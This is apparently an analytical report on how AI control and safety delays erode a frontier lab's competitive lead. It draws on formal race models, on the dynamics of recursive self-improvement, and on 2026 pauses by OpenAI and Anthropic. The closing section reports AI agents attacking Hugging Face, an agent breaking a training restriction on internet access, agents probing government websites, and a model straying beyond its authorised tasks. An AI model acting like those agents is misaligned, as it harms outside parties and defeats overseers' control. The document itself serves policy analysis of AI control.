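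If the lead is six months, these figures imply that Chinese developers would move at about half their usual speed with nobody ahead to learn from. If a smaller American slowdown affected them in proportion, a lead over them would last twice as long as the table shows. But OpenAI and Google don't need Anthropic's models to make progress, so the table needs little correction for a race between those three.

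### Waiting

A complete stop in research shortens the leader's lead by the length of the stop. If Anthropic stopped all research for the 14 days it plans to wait after each new model, a 90-day lead would last about six generations of models. Stopping for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes to require by law would use up the same lead in one or two generations if rivals were exempt.

These are worst cases, because a developer rarely stops everything. If research slows by a fraction d during a wait of w days, the developer loses w × d days. By METR's estimate, d would be about a half even if Anthropic gave up all AI help, so a 14-day wait per generation would set it back a week each time, and the 90-day lead would last about 13 generations. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back 30 to 45 days per generation and use up the lead in two or three generations.

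Longer delays are a greater threat to a lead. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its postponement of at least six weeks if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. A complete six-week stop would use up almost half of a 90-day lead. Postponing a training run uses up less of the lead, since researchers can keep testing ideas for the run in the meantime.

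A delay could even lengthen a company's lead if the company uses it to improve security. AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. If China could steal a model soon after an American company trained it, the company would gain very little by racing to train it.

In practice a leader would lose time in all three ways at once. Suppose it is three months ahead, and control adds 20% to all its computing, slows its pace by 5% through reviews and restrictions, and makes it wait a week every four months. The extra computing cuts the lead to about 2.1 months. The reviews, restrictions and waiting then remove about 0.11 months of lead every month, so the lead lasts about 20 months. If the rival took on half as much of each, the leader would stay in front for about four years. The length of the lead therefore depends heavily on the rival's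 control measures, which a leader usually knows less about than its own.

### When progress feeds on itself

All of this depends on capability growing steadily. It might not under recursive self-improvement, because each new model would speed up the research that leads to the next. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI automates AI research, this feedback could outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. The "explosion" is a rapid acceleration that comes from better software alone, on the same chips.

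Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for when that happens. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing a company needs to train a model of a given capability. Better algorithms affect the search for still better ones directly, by making the next discovery easier or harder. They also affect it indirectly, by producing more capable models, which then do more of the research. The study measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. With no growth in chips or staff, progress accelerates if

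direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

If the sum is below one, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last and progress gradually stalls. If it is exactly one, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

Suppose the leader and its rival follow the same path three months apart, and their first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With invented rates of change, the leader's algorithms would be this many times as efficient as the rival's:

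| Doublings the rival has completed | Each doubling takes 25% longer | Each takes equally long | Each takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 1.4 | 17 |

The lead is three months everywhere in the table. In the last column, by the time the rival has completed eight doublings, those three months put the leader about four doublings ahead, so the same lead is worth far more. If nothing interfered, any number of doublings in that column would fit into 30 months. Endless doubling is impossible, but the process could go a long way before it stopped.

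*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the summary of a talk, offers a guess that software has driven about half of recent AI progress, and that software progress might become, for example, ten times as fast once AI can do all AI research. If computing kept growing as before, overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast. A three-month lead would contain 16.5 months of progress at today's pace. That is about 19 points on Epoch's index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whereas a three-month lead at today's pace is worth 3.5 points.

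### Overhead during an acceleration

A leader that loses a fraction d of its pace takes 1/(1 − d) times as long over the whole path, whether or not the path gets steeper. If the path takes T months at full speed and the rival starts it L months later, the leader still finishes first as long as

d < L / (T + L)

AI Futures Project uses 18 months as an illustration of the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats the top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. For that period, and for the 30 months in the example above, the most a leader could afford to lose is:

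| Lead at the start | Over 18 months | Over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 8% | 5% |
| Three months | 14% | 9% |
| Seven months | 28% | 19% |

A faster acceleration therefore leaves the leader more room for overhead, because the loss has less time to build up. But if the overhead is larger than that, the rival passes the leader when a few weeks matter most.

Computing overhead could delay the leader much more if AI systems do the research. With steady progress, a 20% overhead causes a one-time delay of about 0.9 months. But if AI systems are the researchers, the number the company can run depends on its chips, and the same overhead leaves it with a sixth fewer. If research slows in the same proportion, an 18-month path takes 21.6 months, and the 3.6-month delay erases a three-month lead.

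Proportional slowing is a pessimistic assumption, since losing a sixth of researchers usually reduces discoveries by less than a sixth. But it shows that a developer can't apply the reassuring figure for computing to a period of recursive self-improvement.

A fixed wait also takes up a larger share of each development cycle as new models arrive more often. If a company would otherwise produce a new model every month, a complete halt of 14 days lengthens each cycle by nearly half. One proposal from AI Futures Project would have a similar effect, because it would let companies use a model in their research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since its training ended. The group's modelling suggests that this rule would slow progress less than limits on computing at first, but more at high levels of capability.

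### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI research has already reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration. They rearranged their condition into three factors, whose product has to exceed one:

1. The return to research, which they put at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources that go into research have both roughly tripled each year.
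2. The effect of efficiency on capability, which they put at 6.5. In terms of Epoch's index, this means a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. The extra research that one more point on the index makes possible, for which they found almost no direct evidence.

The product exceeds one if the last factor is above about 0.15, so progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

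For comparison, the researchers used the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. If none of that gain existed in February 2025, productivity rose by about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would take a roughly tenfold gain. The researchers think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, though they also believe the gain per point has been rising.

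Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling computing raises capability as much as doubling efficiency, so the 4.5 points provide another check on the value of computing. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, gaining 4.5 points takes just under four months, close to the Institute for Progress's figure of 3.25 months.

The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on growth rates that could easily be wrong. The study cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency now grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But the threshold could just as easily be higher than calculated. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs have been growing much faster than threefold, each unit of research has achieved less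 than the calculation assumes, which raises the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which used data from computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates of the returns to software research fell on both sides of the threshold, and they describe the underlying measurements as very imperfect. A commenter on a Forethought forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. He worried that readers would mistake the formality of the model for evidence. That worry also applies to the worked numbers here, which illustrate how a lead could grow in value but can't be used to predict whether it will.

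### What could stop the acceleration

A loop can sustain itself for a while and then stop. AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half of the computing in a training run, and AI reduces what one of them needs to a tenth. The whole run then needs 55% as much computing as before. Even if that process needed no computing at all, the run would still need half. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

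Shortages could also interrupt the loop. Researchers need computing to test ideas, so even a large number of clever AI systems might have to wait for experiments. Some algorithms help only in larger training runs, which would require more chips. By one estimate in the study, efficiency has risen 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Companies might also lack good data, or people who can decide which research is worth doing. Better algorithms could relieve some of these shortages by reducing the computing needed for training and experiments. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers diminishing returns, the need to retrain models from scratch and the cost of experiments, and judges none of them decisive.

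These bottlenecks would make a runaway rival less likely, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce the overhead of control. If research is limited by computing power, monitors will take up chips that the researchers badly need. If it is limited by human judgement, the people who review the agents' work may be the ones the company can least spare.

### When a rival's gain becomes decisive

A rival that skips control and overtakes the leader gains a decisive edge only if its capability grows faster than others can copy it. That growth has to last until the rival has some power the others can't resist, and the rival has to use that power before they respond.

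Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly understood a competitor's new technique would still need a new training run, which might take three months. If the front-runner's efficiency doubled every month, the others would fall another three doublings behind in that time. That is about 13 points on Epoch's index, or almost a year of progress at today's pace.

A one-year gap wouldn't be decisive on its own. In May 2024, the best Chinese models were 14 months behind the best American ones, and the United States gained no power that China couldn't resist. But those models were much weaker than systems that could defeat a country's defences, and a gap of the same length could matter far more if only one side had such systems.

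Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in everything that makes an economy or an army strong. A rival could be years ahead at improving algorithms and still have to build factories and persuade customers at an ordinary speed. Hacking is the worrying exception. ChinaTalk describes building cyberattack tools as just coding aimed at someone else's systems, so an advantage in software might quickly become an advantage in attack.

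The leader can also respond. AI Futures Project argues that if Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. The leader would need to see the danger in time and have enough chips to recover. Seeing it in time is difficult when companies keep their best models private. Even if control took half of the American companies' computing power, they would still have about eight times as much as the Chinese companies. A leader has no such reserve against another American company with as many chips.

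The timing of a slowdown also matters. AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in an acceleration, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI can do more safety research in each extra month. But in a race, the leader also loses the most ground by stopping late. In the example where each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the leader gives up a 1.4-fold advantage in efficiency if it stops for three months at the beginning, and a 17-fold advantage if it does so after the rival's eighth doubling.

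## What models of races predict about paying for safety

The conversions into months treat the rival's pace as fixed. In a real race, each developer decides how much delay it can accept for safety partly by guessing what the others will do. Formal models of races reduce that decision to a few equations. In these models, safety is anything that lowers the chance of a disaster but slows the developer down, so AI control is one example.

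### A leader that knows its advantage

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

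A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The paper calls e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to compete as long as

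s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win also gives the second team 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by competing. The leader can set its safety level at twice its lead because its rival fears a disaster too. At an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

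The lead in this formula is a fraction of what complete safety costs. If complete safety would delay the leader by 12 months and it is three months ahead, Δ is 0.25. Applied to leads like those measured between real developers, the formula gives these chances that the leader's AI works:

| Lead | Safety costs 12 months, e = 1 | Safety costs 12 months, e = 0.5 | Safety costs 3 months, e = 1 | Safety costs 3 months, e = 0.5 |
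|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 13% | 27% | 54% | 100% |
| Three months | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Seven months | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In these models, the cost of safety matters as much as the size of the lead, so cutting that cost to a quarter helps the leader exactly as much as quadrupling its lead. These results aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how much enmity there is between two companies or what complete safety would cost.

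Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall risk when nobody knows in advance how large the lead will be. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that ability matters much more than skimping on safety. If the teams learn one another's capabilities before choosing, and μ is below e, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster with μ = 0.5 and an enmity (e) of 1 is 83% for two teams and 92% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 67%. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), and the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 is 75% for two teams and 90% for five. Knowing the capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader with a close rival learns that it can stay ahead only with very little safety.

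### More rivals and a bigger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but has less left for safety. Safety spending lowers the risk of "doom" and delays AGI.

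When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the university's account of the work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

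In these models, consolidation can reduce risk because each firm has fewer rivals to outrun. Restricting computing power slows progress, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, firms put some of their extra resources into safety, which makes AGI safer as well as faster, so a restriction could do harm. Above that number, extra resources increase the risk. A publicly funded project that puts safety before speed could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

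Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to a similar race. The model covers AI Futures Project's 18-month stretch from automated coding to AI that beats the best human experts. Each lab divides its computing between customers, capability research and safety research. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers its cumulative hazard (roughly, the total risk added up over the period) by at least

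Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future value. π is the prize for winning as a share of everything the labs have at stake, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term reflects the prize a lab could take from the others.

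With three labs, the threshold is 8.3% per month of delay. A rule for all the labs together would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because slowing everyone equally leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged. This produces very different races:

| Labs | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
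| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are both inputs from AI Futures Project. Gan chose κ to make three labs race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that competition makes real companies go that fast. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain.

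In this model, falling behind reduces a lab's chance of winning only modestly. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. By the same formula, a lab three months behind two level rivals has a 28% or 29% chance. Labs in the model race hard anyway, because each keeps the whole benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the added danger.

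### When a disaster harms everyone

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team's fear of disaster gives the leader room for safety. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, such fear may not slow anyone. Two equal players each decide when to deploy an AI worth V, which is safe with probability p. The first to deploy pays a cost I and leaves the other a share S of the value. A disaster costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

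- First to deploy: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Second: SpV − (1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Each prefers to go first once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)p)

But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds

(I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p)

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In it, a player deploys at an expected loss to stop the other from going first. If I is 1, S is 0, p is 0.5 and D is 10, the region runs from 2 to 12. If the disaster is ten times worse, so that D is 100, it runs from 2 to 102. A greater danger doesn't delay deployment, and it makes more of the deployments irrational for the world.

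Safety in this model costs time. After τ months of safety research, the AI is safe with probability

p = 1 − exp(−λτ)

If λ is 0.1, six months of research gives 45%, a year gives 70% and two years gives 91%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also make safety depend on time in their 2022 model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe it in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* as a race to implement a risky technology in which the players can learn more by waiting.

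The disaster term cancels in Tan's result because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI instead. If waiting led the rival to wait as well, both would have more time for safety research, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can agree to be careful before the race starts. That agreement is stable if the expected harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first.

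In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below a firm's full speed of 1. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is intermediate, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium.

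When the firms do hold back, a firm that is ahead advances to a certain distance beyond safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. It deliberately spends its lead. If profits grow at a rate G when both firms race, holding back together pays better when the effective rate of disaster from racing exceeds

(1 − g)G

If profits would grow by 40% a year and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, holding back is profitable only when the danger exceeds 20% a year. The threshold is so high because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would hold back at a lower level of danger.

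Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to cheating, so knowing their rivals' capabilities only tells them how close the race is. Real developers adjust repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for a leader deciding whether to disclose its capabilities.

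*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that racers may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race.

A careful leader can be made to hurry by the belief that its rival is careless. If a player thinks its own AI would be safer than the other's, the disaster terms in Tan's model no longer cancel. Going first is then worth an extra D(p₁ − p₂), where p₁ is the chance that its own AI is safe and p₂ is the chance that the rival's is. With the same I and D as before, p₁ = 60% and p₂ = 40%, the extra is 2. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AI with no economic value. Two companies could both reason this way if each thinks it is the more careful one.

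### The assumed cost of safety

None of these models measures how much safety costs. Each builds in a cost and works out what follows:

| Model | How safety sets a developer back | What mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each unit of safety cancels one unit of capability | Lead and enmity |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for safety can't go to speed | Number of firms and their resources |
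| Tan | Safety improves only with time before deployment | How much of the prize the loser gets |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Safety advances at a fixed speed, and firms can wait for it | Danger and speed of safety research |
| Gan | Safety research takes 5% of computing, and delay gives it more time | Prize, number of labs and danger |

The models therefore can't show whether control overhead will stay small. If adequate control delays a leader by two weeks, then under Armstrong and colleagues' formula a seven-week lead is enough for it to accept the whole delay, even at an enmity of 1. If control adds a year because people have to check the work, the same lead covers about an eighth of the delay. The two-week case resembles the cost of computing for monitors, while pessimists expect the one-year case for much stronger models.

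Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes that half the effort gives half the safety. A leader with a short lead could do much better than the table of leads suggests if a simple monitor and a good sandbox prevent most of the danger, or much worse if a single missed act of sabotage is enough to cause a disaster.

The models also tend to overstate net overhead. In them, safety never makes a developer faster, and disasters harm everyone, so a careless developer never has an accident that harms only itself. A leader's caution can also give its rivals a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms deploy too early, but can also make them hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

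Growing computing power reduces the time a lab loses by slowing down. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research computing takes 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only four months because the lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. A pause works similarly, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). It delays the next milestone by the full length of the pause, but the lab then moves faster and makes up part of the lost time by the end. This helps little if the rival overtakes the lab at the next milestone.

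### What companies have put in writing

If a developer's safety spending depends on its rivals, we would expect its written commitments to make exceptions for what rivals do, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's have. Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rivals kept advancing.

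This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts, which is that a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no safety precautions unless enmity is also low. Leads over American rivals have been so short that Anthropic might rarely meet the condition, depending on what counts as significant.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests that an unconditional promise might have persuaded rivals to slow down, and that the change could have removed this influence, because a promise that lapses when a rival gets close gives that rival no reason to slow. It is unclear how much influence Anthropic gave up. In Gan's model, when one of three evenly matched labs slows slightly, the other two slow in response only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

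The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and establish that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

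This reasoning, like Tan's, is that a safeguard is pointless if the same disaster will happen anyway. It is fairly persuasive for misuse, because refusing to give dangerous instructions prevents less harm once anyone can get them from a rival's model. It is much weaker for control, because a rival's uncontrolled agents don't make OpenAI's own agents safer. In Gan's model each lab adds to the total danger, so a second careless developer makes things worse. The promise not to increase overall risk would therefore still rule out relaxing control in many cases.

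Both clauses are consistent with the models but are only weak evidence for them. A company worried only about sales might write the same exceptions, and the people who wrote these policies presumably knew the arguments about races. Neither clause specifies how much safety the company would give up for a given number of months of lead.

### Common rules and who gains from them

A safety rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage because the burden falls on all of them. If every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model had to adopt a safety level of 0.9, the most capable team would still win, and the chance of disaster would be 10% however small its lead.

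One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. When one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the rule bound all three. The lab that cuts back also gives up much of its chance of winning the prize.

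A rule's effect also depends on what it covers. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside audits but does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of computing without such a limit reduced the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because the labs took computing away from customers and raced harder. With a common limit on capability research as well, the chance fell to about 4%.

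A national rule does not bind foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months ahead of a follower, using AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower would need a year to catch up if the leader halted. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months. In this model, some domestic rules raise global risk, such as making companies wait before they use a new AI model in research. The wait slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up using AI that is very capable but less safe.

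An international agreement avoids this only if each side can detect cheating in time to respond. That gets harder as a pause goes on because both sides keep adding chips, so a secret project would reach the frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months.

Critics suspect that common rules would mainly protect the companies already in front. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could protect incumbents' profits. The models give the critics some support. If everyone slows equally, the order stays the same, which benefits whoever is first. A newcomer would also have to spread the engineering costs of control over fewer users and agents. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explicitly argue for fewer competitors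 in their case for consolidation.

Gan's common rule also maximises the labs' combined payoff and gives no weight to customers, so it sets the pace a cartel would choose. Customers who want better models might benefit from a faster pace. But the calculation also leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, and counting those could justify an even slower pace.

A rule that benefits a company isn't necessarily a pretext. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support common constraints because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That motive is self-interested but also serves the public. It is more useful to judge a rule by what it restricts than by whether a company benefits from it. Gan distinguishes standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting such standards from competition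 law would be harmless. A rule that applies only above a high level of capability would spare most newcomers but still bind the challenger closest to overtaking the leader.

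## What happened when leading companies slowed down in 2026

Some race models predict that when a leader slows down, its rivals will too, while others predict that they will speed up. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down more than once in 2026, which gives some evidence of how rivals respond and what a company loses by delaying. This evidence is hard to interpret because the companies had several reasons for waiting, only some of which concerned control.

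| Period in 2026 | What the company held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of its Mythos-class models | Misuse by hackers |
| Summer | Anthropic: some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Models reached outside systems during tests |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning and its largest planned training run | Safety of its own research after the Hugging Face attack |
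| From late September | OpenAI: tool-using work with its most capable models | An agent broke a restriction during training |
| October | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model strayed beyond its authorised tasks |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next base model | Theft of weights, and alignment |

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, but until June it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It released them generally once it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that, by waiting, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

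Epoch AI's index allows a rough check of this claim. Anthropic took first place on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, which scores within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released around 23 April. If Anthropic's February models were already as good as Fable 5, it could have led the public ranking with a two-to-three-month head start over OpenAI. Instead, OpenAI held first place for the whole period, and Anthropic had almost no measurable lead when it released Fable 5. If the February models were weaker than Fable 5, as they may have been, Anthropic gave up less.

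The restriction reduced Anthropic's public lead, but it applied to customers, so it did not necessarily slow the company's own research. It also kept the models away from companies that might have copied them. In October, about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched it at exploiting software flaws. That gap is close to the usual American lead over China.

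The sales Anthropic lost are harder to measure. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter, so a model withheld for four months could miss much of its best earning period. But Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter, when Mythos was withheld most of the time, and only 45% in the third, after the release. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) blames the slower third quarter partly on users' dislike of several Claude models, competition from Astra and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps the data of Fable's users. Because so much else changed, we can't tell from the revenue figures how much the restriction cost.

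Some observers doubted from the start that safety was Anthropic's only motive for restricting the model's release. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Richard Whaling of Charlemagne Labs, a cybersecurity startup, who shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but suspected that the company had other motives. The article pointed to the model's cost as a possible one. Fortune also reported that the restricted release appealed to companies' security chiefs, which could help Anthropic win large customers. Any such sales would offset part of the loss from the restriction.

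The restriction also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to the software blog Tech Trenches.

### OpenAI stops work twice

OpenAI first paused after it discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August.

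On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Astra took first place on Epoch's index by two points, so OpenAI didn't lose the top position by pausing. The pause may have shortened OpenAI's lead, though probably by less than two weeks, since much of its research continued.

Google kept releasing models during this period. By early September it had released four of its smaller Gemini Flash models in 106 days, but not its next flagship, Fortune (2026) reported. Google said it had sped up work on the latest Flash model by using AI agents that ran in long loops, repeatedly evaluating and refining the models. This is an early form of the automated research that recursive self-improvement would involve, and Google was doing it while OpenAI was restricting its agents. But there is little sign that Google was reacting to the pause, since it was already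 planning in July to release Flash models almost monthly, according to 9to5Google.

In August, PYMNTS described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. But by mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was saying that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

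OpenAI's second pause came less than three weeks after Astra's launch. On 20 September, an agent broke a restriction during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

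A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, so it still had a new product to sell.

The next Astra, GPT-6.2, appeared on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later than GPT-6.1 would have arrived, depending on the day in October OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 scored 5.2 points more than the first Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. Customers waited longer, but they may have got a larger upgrade than GPT-6.1 would have been.

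OpenAI remained more cautious after the pause than it had been before. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters, so the overhead of safety controls continued.

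### Anthropic postpones pretraining

Anthropic confirmed in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company did so to strengthen protection against theft of its model weights and other intellectual property. On 30 November, Amodei said the delay had lasted at least six weeks, from November to January, and was also meant to improve alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he said no safety incident had caused it.

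Anthropic's smaller experiments have continued. Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

The delay cannot have affected the quality of the models Anthropic was selling in November, because Anthropic had pretrained them before the delay began. If Anthropic loses its position because of the delay, the public rankings will probably show it only in 2027, when the models built on the postponed run reach customers.

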